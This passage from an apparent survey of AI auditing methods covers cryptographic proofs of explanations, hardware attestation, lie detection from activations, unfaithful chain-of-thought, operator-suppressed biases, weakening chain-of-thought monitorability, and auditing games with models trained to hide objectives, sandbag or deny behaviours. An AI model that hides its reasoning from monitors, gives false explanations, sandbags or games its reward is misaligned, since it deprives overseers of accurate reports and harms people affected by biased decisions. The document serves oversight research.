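| LIME explanation (ExpProof) | Two layers of 16 units | 1.2 minutes | 0.11 seconds |
| BorderLIME explanation (ExpProof) | Two layers of 16 units | 4.9 minutes | 0.30 seconds |
| One image comparison (Esposito and colleagues) | 463 parameters | 1 to 18 minutes | 0.04 to 0.24 seconds |
| One image comparison (Esposito and colleagues) | 23,365 parameters | 18 to 32 minutes | 0.23 to 0.48 seconds |
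| Score-CAM explanation (Esposito and colleagues) | Image network | About 2.3 hours | About 0.5 seconds |

The ranges depend on whether the settings favour speed or numerical precision. The two systems' times are not directly comparable because ExpProof ran on a 64-processor server and the image system on a laptop.

The operator has to generate a proof for each explanation, which the recipient can then check with almost no effort. At 1.2 minutes per proof, 1,000 refusals a day would keep a server like the one Yadav and colleagues used busy for about 20 hours. A bank could manage that, but its real model is probably much larger than the ones they tested.

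Esposito and colleagues also left part of the explanation outside the proof. The operator computes the network's activation maps separately and publishes a hash, or short fingerprint, of them. The hash commits the operator to those maps but doesn't by itself prove that the network produced them.

### Proofs for language models

Cryptographic proofs are much harder to produce for language models, because each answer takes far more computation. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that the software library behind both ExpProof and the image system ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine once the part of a language model under test reached a width of 512. Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. *NanoZK* avoids the problem by proving each layer separately. At a width of 768, one part of a layer took 6.3 seconds to prove, or 43 seconds including the initial set-up. *Zero-Knowledge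 Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a version of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from China, that lets users check an answer using only the public commitment.

*Sable* (2026) reports proofs for three complete language models. Each proof is about 110 to 500 megabytes and takes 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core. The proofs are not yet zero-knowledge. They reveal enough about the weights that a company using them for a secret model would be publishing it, so they are useful only for open models.

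If a LIME explanation needs 300 answers and each has its own *Sable* proof, the auditor has to check 33 to 150 gigabytes of proofs, which would take 1.6 to 4.7 hours.

A verifier can do less work by checking only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to every activation in the network, and the verifier picks a random path from the output back to the input. At each unit on the path, she checks that the activation follows from the weights and the preceding activations. One path covers very little of a large network, so she can miss a false activation elsewhere and must decide how many paths to check.

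### Proving how the operator trained the model

ExpProof holds the model's weights fixed but doesn't show how they were produced. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could train a model to give harmless explanations and biased decisions, then produce valid proofs of those explanations. They suggest adding a proof of training, which shows that a stated algorithm, run on a committed dataset, produced the committed model. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) provides the first such proof for XGBoost, a popular method for building sets of decision trees that suits tabular data such as credit records. The proof does not reveal the data or the model.

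A proof of training rules out edited parameters and a training procedure with a hidden second aim. Soft manipulation remains possible, because a bank can train 1,000 models honestly and prove the training of the one it likes. To prevent that, the auditor needs a plan that the bank registered in advance.

Proof that a model was trained honestly does not rule out manipulated training data. Luck and colleagues show that a model honestly trained on data engineered to pass an audit can score over 99% on the audit cases and under 30% on fresh ones. Six of the nine published certification schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable, usually because the operator could know the audit cases before committing to a model.

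Their remedy is to fix the order of events:

1. The operator commits to its model.
2. Only then does the auditor draw fresh cases at random from the relevant population and send them.
3. The operator proves how the committed model performs on those cases.

The model can't have been built around cases that nobody had drawn yet. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most *t*. She draws *n* cases and accepts the model if its error on them is no more than *t* + *δ*. The chance that she rejects a model that meets the standard, and the chance that she accepts one whose true error is above *t* + 2*δ*, are each at most

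$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

With 10,000 randomly chosen cases, the chance that the observed error differs from the true error by more than two percentage points is less than one in a thousand. If the limit is 5%, the auditor would accept an observed error of up to 7% and could be confident that the true error was no more than 9%. To halve the two-point margin, she would need 40,000 cases. She also needs new cases for every audit, since the operator has seen the old ones.

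Other proofs concern the training data. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves that an answer comes from a model trained on an authorised dataset. Creating the proof took 0.84 seconds in a test with a medical version of the language model Llama 3.1. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) covers a different kind of explanation, which estimates how the model would have behaved with other training records. Checking such an estimate requires retraining the model several times, but the number of retrainings does not grow with the size of the dataset.

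### Hardware that certifies which code ran

An auditor could also use the secure hardware that Cai and colleagues suggested for language models. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor so isolated that even the computer's operating system can't read or change what runs there. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check which software was loaded there, a procedure called remote attestation. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code and data it has loaded and signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the signature is genuine and the fingerprint matches the version the auditor approved, she has evidence that the machine started with that software.

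In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run a complete audit inside a trusted execution environment. The operator loads its model and the auditor loads her code and test data. The machine then runs the tests and sends the signed results to a public registry. The operator can keep its weights secret from the auditor, who can also keep her test cases private. Users can later verify that they are using the model that passed.

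Secure hardware runs ordinary software, so nobody has to translate LIME or SHAP into a form that a proof system can handle. That makes it the more practical choice for large models, but the auditor must trust the manufacturer, the chip's design and the list of approved fingerprints. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require that trust, and it is already fast enough to use for a small credit model.

Attestation also doesn't establish whether the approved code is deceptive. If the code contains a scaffolding wrapper, the hardware will certify it anyway. Someone has to read the code before approving its fingerprint, so the auditor still needs records access or has to rely on a person who has it.

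### A correct explanation can still mislead

A proof that the bank ran LIME correctly doesn't protect against LIME's own weaknesses. The doctored loan weights, which made gender look negligible by adding large, offsetting weights for income and taxes, would pass every check in ExpProof. The system would prove that LIME, run as specified, attributes almost nothing to gender. Likewise, if the bank commits to background data consisting of the men it picked to make sex look less important, a proof of SHAP would certify −12 points for sex instead of −18.

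As Luck and colleagues recommend, the auditor can have the bank commit to its weights before she chooses the explanation method, the settings and the background records. The bank then cannot tailor its weights to her choices, though it could still have trained them to mislead several common methods at once.

An auditor can also ask for proof of a bound on the model's unfairness, rather than proof of an explanation. *FairZK* (2025) provides this for secret models. For neural networks, most of the work goes into proving how much each layer can magnify differences between inputs.

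An even simpler option combines proofs with the search for incoherent pairs. After the bank has committed to a model, the auditor sends pairs of real applications that differ only in ethnicity, and the bank returns each decision with a proof. At the average rate Le Merrer and Trédan measured, 107 pairs were enough to find an incoherent one with 99% confidence. That takes 214 model evaluations, fewer than the 300 in a single ExpProof explanation. The proofs prevent the bank from answering with a different model, and the result doesn't depend on LIME, SHAP or any background data. The test can still miss discrimination through proxies such as postcode.

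## How detection improves as access deepens

Most of the tests so far come from studies that fixed the auditor's access in advance, so their results provide little evidence of how much one more level of access would help. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied access directly, along with the number of queries and the auditor's computing capacity, for three tasks: detecting false answers from an operator, estimating a fairness gap, and detecting lies by language models.

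### How the study works

The auditor is represented by a detector, a small neural network trained on cases where the researchers know the correct answer. At the lowest level of access, the detector receives only the model's prediction. The next level adds the raw score behind the prediction, and later levels add the activations of the hidden layers, one layer at a time, from the output back towards the input. Computing capacity is the number of adjustable parameters in the detector.

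The detector has a separate block for each level of access. When the detector gains a new level of access, the researchers freeze the existing blocks, train a new one on the new information, and combine their outputs. They do 64 runs for each combination of access, queries and capacity, and plot the best result.

Each line on the plot joins combinations of access and number of queries that give equally good detection, like a contour line on a map. If a line runs from "many queries, little access" to "few queries, much access", the auditor can make up for less access with more queries, or for fewer queries with more access. If it runs parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve detection.

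Goyal and colleagues point out that a different detector design might do better with the same resources, so their scores are lower bounds on what those resources allow. However, plotting the best of 64 runs slightly overstates the detector's typical performance. In one lie-detection setting, the average run had an AUROC of 0.78 and the best had 0.81.

### Answers computed on a different input

For the manipulation task, the researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers, each with five input features and its own randomly generated data. To falsify an answer, the operator returns the model's genuine response to a different input that gets the opposite prediction. For example, an auditor might submit an application that a bank's model refuses, and the bank would return the model's response to a similar application that it approves. At deeper levels of access, the raw score and activations also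 come from the other input. The detector uses the submitted input and the reported response to predict whether the two belong together. Half the responses in the test were false, and the detector was not trained on any of the test classifiers or queries.

| The detector also sees | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | Stays near 0.50 |
| Raw score | +0.08 |
| Last hidden layer | +0.06 |
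| Middle hidden layer | Almost none |
| First hidden layer | +0.05 |

These gains add up to an average of about 0.69. That average includes detectors trained on a single query per classifier, which were close to guessing at every level. Without them, the average would be about 0.74. Gains from more queries levelled off at around 100 per classifier, and increasing capacity beyond that of the smallest detectors rarely helped.

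A prediction alone doesn't help here because the detector has no information about the classifier that made it. The classifiers disagree about which applications to approve, so "approved" is as plausible as "refused". The model computes the first hidden layer directly from the input, so that layer probably helps because it retains details that later layers discard.

How much the raw score helps an auditor depends on how carefully the operator chooses the substitute. In the main experiment, the researchers picked false responses with about the same confidence as the true ones. In a comparison without this matching, they took the closest input with the opposite prediction. The false responses then had scores close to the cutoff, and the raw score was enough for near-perfect detection.

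The 0.50 is a limit of this detector, not of black-box access in general. The detector judges one response at a time, and the "queries" in this task are training examples from other classifiers, not questions to the suspect operator. An auditor who asks one operator many questions can compare the answers with one another, as CAD-Detect does, or with answers she already knows, as *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* proposes.

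### Being shown activations and recomputing them

Even the deepest level in this experiment is grey-box access, because the detector sees activations that the operator supplies but never gets the weights. An auditor with the weights could run the submitted application through the model herself. Since every false response reverses the prediction, she would catch all of them if she had the production model. This would also take little compute, because each classifier has only 865 weights and constants, fewer than most of the detectors have.

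The auditor could do better than the detector even without the weights. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies each of the five inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Six honest responses in which the unit is active are normally enough to solve for the five weights and the constant. She can then predict the unit's activation for any other application and check whether the reported one matches.

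Such a check shows that the reported values are consistent with one another, but the operator could have taken all of them from a harmless model. Goyal and colleagues argue that many layers of activations are harder to fake than a single answer. That seems right if the operator invents the values, but an operator who swaps models can report real ones. None of the simulated operators tried inventing values or swapping models.

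The same distinction arises when a customer wants to check that a provider is running the language model it advertises. *TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider publish a compressed record of the model's activations, so that a third party can rerun the model on the same text and compare. Uncompressed, the final activations for 100,000 long queries to a 70-billion-parameter model would fill 6.7 terabytes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar record to detect a model stored at 4-bit precision from two tokens of output, with an AUROC above 0.999.

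A match still doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. As Karvonen and colleagues explain, a provider could produce the text in some other way, run the genuine model over it, and record the resulting activations. To rule this out, the auditor has to reproduce the choice of each token. Many systems choose a token by computing, for each candidate *i*,

$$z_i=\ell_i+T\,g_i$$

and taking the candidate with the highest *z*. Here *ℓᵢ* is the model's raw score for the token, *T* is the temperature, and *gᵢ* is a random number fixed by a seed. If the auditor has the weights and the seed, she can recompute every *z* and measure how far the provider's token *t*\* falls short of the winner:

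$$\delta=\max_i z_i-z_{t^*}$$

An honest provider should have a *δ* of zero almost everywhere. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and averaging *δ* over 300 tokens detected the 4-bit model with an AUROC above 0.999.

The auditor can't insist on a perfect match, because tiny rounding differences between machines sometimes change a token and everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with no deliberate randomness, gave 80 different outputs. So the auditor needs honest runs to set a threshold for how much mismatch to accept. Rounding matters much less for a credit model that makes one decision per application, because it could reverse that decision only if the score were almost exactly at the cutoff.

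### Why measuring a fairness gap takes queries

In the second task, the detector receives a batch of 4 to 100 queries with a classifier's responses and estimates the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 classifiers for this task, with gaps of many sizes. With a reasonably large detector, going from the smallest batch to the largest reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

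The gap in approval rates between two groups is a property of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see, but she has seen too few of them. Suppose she splits *n* queries equally between two groups that both have approval rates near 50%. If she simply counts approvals, the standard error of the gap is about 1/√*n*, which is 50 percentage points with 4 queries and 10 points with 100. Activations give her more information about the people she has sampled, but most of her uncertainty is about everyone else.

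Larger detectors also reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, but some of that reduction comes from the design. In the main results, the detector received each batch of 100 queries as 5,450 numbers, most of them distances between pairs of responses, so a detector limited to 10,000 parameters could have only two units per layer. An auditor who subtracts one approval rate from another needs hardly any computing capacity.

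### Lies by language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts from four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each transcript contains a question about whether a simple statement is true. A system prompt had told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The detector sees the question and the reply, but not the system prompt. This table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest detectors:

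| The detector sees | 100 training transcripts | 3,000 training transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On average, 3,000 transcripts with log-probabilities did slightly worse than 100 transcripts with a hidden layer (0.90 against 0.92). The result varied a lot between models. The larger set did better for Mistral (0.88 against 0.85), equally well for Gemma, and much worse for Qwen (0.88 against 0.98).

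One layer was nearly enough here, whereas in the manipulation task the layer nearest the input still helped. The architecture probably explains the difference. The small classifiers reduce 32 units to 16 and then 8, losing information at each step. In a language model, each layer adds to the residual stream, so a late layer can still contain much of what the earlier ones computed.

The experiment may overstate the value of hidden layers for two reasons. First, the researchers obtained the activations by running each transcript through the model with its system prompt included. Goyal and colleagues raise the possibility that the activations reveal the instruction to deceive rather than the lie itself, and an auditor with records access could read that instruction directly. Second, the text-only detector was weak because it received only a compressed count of the words. The lies were wrong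 answers to easy questions, such as whether Bishkek is a city, so an auditor with an encyclopaedia could catch them from the text alone.

The detectors did much worse on three kinds of lie that were not in their training data: denying knowledge of the answer to a dangerous question, picking a wrong option on purpose, and misdescribing the model's own character. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC on these lies was 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the kind in the training data. When the model picked a wrong option on purpose, the AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing.

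A detector with access to hidden layers can learn details specific to one kind of lie, and more training examples may make it more specialised. Increasing the training set from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered these detectors' scores on unfamiliar lies by about 0.02 on average. Access still helped overall. The average score was 0.54 with text alone and 0.68 with every layer, across the eight combinations of model and lie type for which the study reports both figures.

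### Other studies that vary access

Several other studies keep the audit task the same and change what the auditor can see. Most find that an auditor needs far fewer queries when it can see the numbers a model computes just before its answer, such as log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability test for changed models uses about 48 tokens, while the text comparison they tested it against uses about 49,000 and detects less. A third test, based on multiple-choice algebra questions, came close to the log-probability test (an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.915) but used about 220,000 tokens.

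*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) derives mathematically how much deeper access reduces the work of an auditor checking an operator's claimed statistics. With black-box access to the population, she needs a number of fresh samples proportional to 1/*g*², where *g* is the gap she wants to detect. If she can choose the random inputs to the program that generates the cases, she needs a number of calls to it proportional to 1/*g*. Ignoring constant factors, detecting a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 samples with black-box access and 100 calls when she can choose the inputs.

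The evidence on activations is more mixed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool was black-box and raised that to 58.0%, using a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with stronger training against confession.

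Some of those white-box tools found relevant evidence. One tool highlighted features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that evidence for a behaviour is easier to find than to interpret.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tries to identify which task someone has poisoned in a language model's training data. With the same prompts, a score based on next-token probabilities placed the poisoned task among the three most suspicious ones for 66 models. Scores based on hidden states did so for only 25 models, and scores based on attention outputs for 29. The internal signals succeeded every time only when the auditor could also compare the model with clean models that had the same fine-tuning, which an auditor would rarely have. The study calls its probability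 score black-box, although an auditor needs grey-box access to get the probabilities.

Activations therefore seem to help most when the auditor has something to compare them with. Goyal and colleagues' detectors had labelled examples, and Karvonen and colleagues' verifier had its own copy of the model. The agent in *AuditBench* had neither labelled examples of the behaviour nor a clean copy of the model.

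Two papers disagree about whether an auditor needs a model's weights for membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the model's training data. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) regards black-box tests as nearly as good as white-box ones, because earlier theory suggested that the best test depends mainly on the model's error on the record. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) proves that this theory fails for models trained by stochastic gradient descent, a standard method, and that the best possible test needs the weights. The proof does not show how much better that test is in practice.

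### How far this applies to explanations

The manipulation task involves false answers, but many doctored explanations come with true ones. In the loan model with doctored weights, every decision, score and activation is genuine, so a detector that looks for mismatches between inputs and responses would find none. It would also find none if the bank picked convenient background data or chose one model out of hundreds. The task is closest to fairwashing through false audit answers. It also resembles scaffolding, except that an operator who uses scaffolding runs a different model on the right input.

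The exact scores are unlikely to carry over even to those cases. The classifiers used artificial data with five inputs, while German Credit has 24 features and Communities and Crime has 100. The detector also learned from about 1,050 classifiers whose false responses were labeled. A real auditor would have to create such examples, and the drop from 0.99 to 0.67 on unfamiliar lies suggests that her detector could score much lower if the operator's method differed from hers. The simulation also did not include an operator who knew about the detector or tried to avoid it.

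*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) analyses an auditor who sees only a model's decisions and their explanations, and checks whether they are consistent. She can need a prohibitively large number of queries, especially when there are many features. The number depends heavily on how local the explanations are. If each explanation covers only a small neighbourhood of similar cases, she can contradict it only with another case from that neighbourhood, and with many features she may hardly ever find one.

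An auditor can avoid that search if the operator has to name the tool, settings, random seed and background data behind each attribution. She can then recompute the attribution for the same case and compare the two, using only the access that the tool requires. A match proves that the operator reported the tool's output correctly, but the tool may still have been fooled.

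## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

A bank could also have a language model read its loan applications and write both the decision and the reasons. The explanation is then text that the model generates like any other, not a set of scores that LIME or SHAP computes from the model's behaviour. It can therefore sound convincing and still misstate what the decision depended on.

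In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, act as a loan officer. They submitted two versions of an application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model refused one and approved the other, and neither explanation mentioned religion. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which was an insurmountable concern in the refusal but was outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

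### Three causes of a false explanation

A model may give false reasons for its answer even though nobody intended it to. Claude's explanation in the religion test was false but not doctored, because nobody had told Claude to favour one faith or to keep quiet about doing so.

Training can also shape what a model writes about itself. To do this deliberately to the test models in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues collected replies in which a model admitted its behaviour, had another model remove the admissions, and trained on the edited replies. It can also happen by accident. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose work Young (2026) reviews in *Lie to Me*, studied models that learned to exploit hints during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

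Finally, the operator can alter the text, using a system prompt to tell the model what to leave out, a filter to delete sentences, or a summariser (usually a second, cheaper model) to rewrite the whole explanation. The model may have given its reasons correctly in text that the reader never sees.

An auditor needs a different comparison to isolate each cause:

| Cause | What the auditor compares | What she needs |
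|---|---|---|
| The model misreports its reasons | The stated reasons and the effect of changing the input | Queries and, preferably, the full reasoning text |
| Training shaped the explanation | The operator's model and the version before the operator trained it | Access to both versions |
| Software altered the explanation | The model's raw output and the text that users receive | The system prompt, the surrounding code and a direct connection to the model |

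### Changing the input and reading the reply

An auditor who sees only the final text can still change the input and check whether the stated reason accounts for the change in the answer. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding misleading cues to reasoning problems, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention the cues.

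Turpin and colleagues chose their cues by hand. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and lists concepts that might affect the decision, such as religion or a formal writing style.
2. For each concept, it writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the concept and one that removes it. Another model discards concepts whose versions differ in other ways, which eliminated 42% of them.
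3. The model under test decides both versions.
4. Where the two decisions differ, a checking model reads the explanations. If more than 30% of them cite the concept as a reason, the concept counts as stated.
5. A statistical test checks whether the decisions flip mostly in one direction.

The last step is necessary because a language model can change its answer by chance, so a single incoherent pair is not proof. If *b* applicants get the loan only in the first version and *c* only in the second, McNemar's test computes

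$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose that out of 2,500 applicants, 220 get the loan only when described as members of a minority religion, and 130 only when described as members of the majority religion. The test statistic is (220 − 130)²/(220 + 130), or about 23. By chance alone, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. An auditor who tests 100 concepts at once should use a threshold of about 12.

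Claude's real result was similar. It approved applicants of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its responses cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In the loan task, five of the seven models favoured women, but their responses did not mention this. Both of Google's Gemma models favoured applicants who wrote formally.

The test can miss a model that favors one religion in some applications and the other in others. If changing the religion turns as many rejections into approvals as approvals into rejections, *b* equals *c* and the statistic is zero. The auditor can check for this by submitting identical applications twice. If the decision changes more often between applications that differ only in religion than between identical ones, religion matters even though neither group benefits overall.

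An auditor looking for false explanations should also have the checking model put denials in a separate category. Arcuschin and colleagues count a concept as stated even if the explanation dismisses it. The model Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If a model's decisions depend on ethnicity, that sentence is a false denial, which is worse than not mentioning ethnicity.

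### What the full reasoning text adds

Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they reply. Chen and colleagues measured how often this text includes an acknowledgement of a hint that influenced the answer. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer and had another model judge whether the reasoning text mentioned relying on the hint.

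Models admitted using the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by kind of hint, from 79.4% for the stolen answer key to 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. An auditor therefore can't test a model with one kind of hint and assume that it will admit using other kinds as often.

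Young also searched for keywords related to the hints, separately in the reasoning text and in the final reply:

| Model | Reasoning text mentions the hint | Final reply mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| Average of all 12 models | 87.5% | 28.6% |

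Young interprets the gap as models suppressing the admission. A simpler explanation is that a short reply leaves out most of the model's reasoning, including any mention of the hint. Either way, an auditor who sees only the reply misses most of the admissions.

The percentages depend heavily on the method. A second procedure, which combined keywords with three judging models, put the overall rate at 82.6% and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in the earlier one, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, since each model answered each question only once without a hint. An auditor could estimate how many by adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint and counting how often the answer moves to the same option.

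### When the operator shows only a summary

Many operators don't show a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) tabulated vendors' documentation in May 2026 and found that OpenAI returned only summaries. It found that Anthropic had options to show the reasoning in full, summarise it or omit it, and omitted it by default for some models. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the hidden reasoning of several Claude models was about five times as long as the summary.

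Companies have a commercial and a security reason to show a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the exact text, because a competitor can train its own model on that text. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) presents protecting exact reasoning traces as a matter of cyber safety. A company can therefore summarize the reasoning with no intent to deceive and still leave out the sentence an auditor needs.

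An auditor who gets both the raw text and the summary can test the summariser. Suppose the summary keeps 80% of the raw text's references to debt but only 5% of its references to religion. If the raw text gives the two reasons similar weight, ordinary shortening should not produce such a large difference, so she would have grounds to examine the summariser's instructions.

### How much the reasoning text can be trusted

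Even the full reasoning may contain steps that had no effect on the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tests this by cutting the reasoning off partway and having the model answer from there. The answer stayed the same or improved more often when the cut came at a step that looked confabulated than when it came at a comparable step elsewhere. Many such steps seem to come after the model has settled on its answer, although in some harder tasks the model does change course midway. To run this test, an auditor needs an interface that lets her supply part of the reasoning.

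Reasoning text is still valuable evidence. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's reasoning may be far more effective at detecting misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. The underlying study, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, found that asking the model follow-up questions also helps.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning text when told to. The company considered this good news because such models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning from a monitor.

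By November the outlook for monitoring models through their reasoning had worsened. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied what makes models better at controlling their reasoning text and at solving problems without writing any. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can improve the first ability. Some changes in architecture and lower perplexity (more accurate prediction of text) improve the second. They call the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity.

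The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, cites the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

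A loan decision rarely takes as much reasoning as 40 minutes of mathematics. A model capable of that much reasoning could weigh the whole application without writing down the deciding factor, so an auditor should not treat a reasoning text that omits the factor as proof that it played no part.

### Reading the system prompt and the software

Changing the input can reveal a bias that the operator put into the system prompt. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour applicants based on 20 concepts. In half of the 80 tests, the instructions also told the model to keep the bias out of its reasoning. The automated search detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and identified the direction of each correctly. It missed the other six because the checking model misclassified ordinary financial language as an admission of bias. In the 40 tests where the model stated its bias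 openly, the search classified every bias as stated.

This kind of detection doesn't show whether the bias came from the model or from its instructions. An auditor with access to the system prompt can read those instructions and rerun the same pairs of applications without them. If the bias disappears, the system prompt caused it. If the decisions stay the same but the model starts giving religion as a reason, the model was already biased and the prompt was hiding it.

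The auditor should repeat the comparison with each filter or summariser switched off, because a later program may delete the admission even if the system prompt does not suppress it. She also needs evidence that the software she has read is the software in use, for the same reason that she needs to confirm which model is in production.

### What log-probabilities and activations add

An auditor who sees only decisions misses any influence too weak to flip them. With log-probabilities, she can measure the shift in the model's answer directly:

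$$\text{shift}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left|p_i-p'_i\right|$$

Here *pᵢ* and *p′ᵢ* are the probabilities of answer *i* before and after the change. If a different religion lowers the probability of approval from 90% to 60%, the shift is 0.30, even though approval is still the most likely answer. Arcuschin and colleagues describe a test by Siegel and colleagues (2024) that uses this kind of shift. Faithful explanations should mention a factor more often when changing it has a larger effect.

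This works best with a model that answers immediately. Once a model has written several paragraphs in favour of refusal, the probability of "refused" is usually close to 100%, because the decision follows from the text already written. The auditor then has to sample the model's reasoning many times and average the results, which removes much of the advantage over counting decisions.

Activations can help rule out other explanations for a bias. In the hiring task, for example, female names might appear more often in résumés from certain occupations. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that their black-box test can't fully rule out such explanations. They cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that models' internal representations of demographic groups cause similar biases. Activations are less reliable for telling whether the model is lying, since the detectors that recognised familiar lies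 almost perfectly did much worse on unfamiliar ones.

### Auditing games

In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested deeper access by training a language model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could use only the interface and did not find it.

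This result is suggestive, but it comes from a single game. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was the restricted team. The other teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which an auditor needs more.

A second game concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues found in 2025 that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

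*AuditBench* allows a broader comparison, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. Black-box tools did best overall, but results differed greatly between behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs through ordinary conversation, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It did slightly better, with 15, using a black-box tool that wrote the beginning of the model's replies.

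Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this behaviour. The agent found it in 15 of 16 runs when it had a tool that made the model write the user's message instead of its own reply. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated such users.

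One internal tool, honesty steering, changes a model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers. It lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because it led models to report faults they did not have. An auditor who relied on those reports could have accused an honest operator.

The successful black-box tools still require more than an ordinary chat window. They write the beginning of the model's reply, make the model write the user's part, or remove the chat format. Many commercial interfaces don't allow this, but an auditor with the weights can always do it. The benchmark is good evidence that flexible questioning can work, but it doesn't show that access to the bank's customer chatbot would be enough.

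Neither approach worked well on the hardest group, models that had learned their behaviour from demonstrations and had received the stronger training against confession. The average success rate was 22.2%, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary conversation.

### Whether the test models are realistic

These comparisons also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 models from an earlier benchmark, each of which followed a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had taught the models to answer only "yes" or "no". When asked for an explanation, one model gave no reasons, so questioning it was less useful than questioning a normal model.

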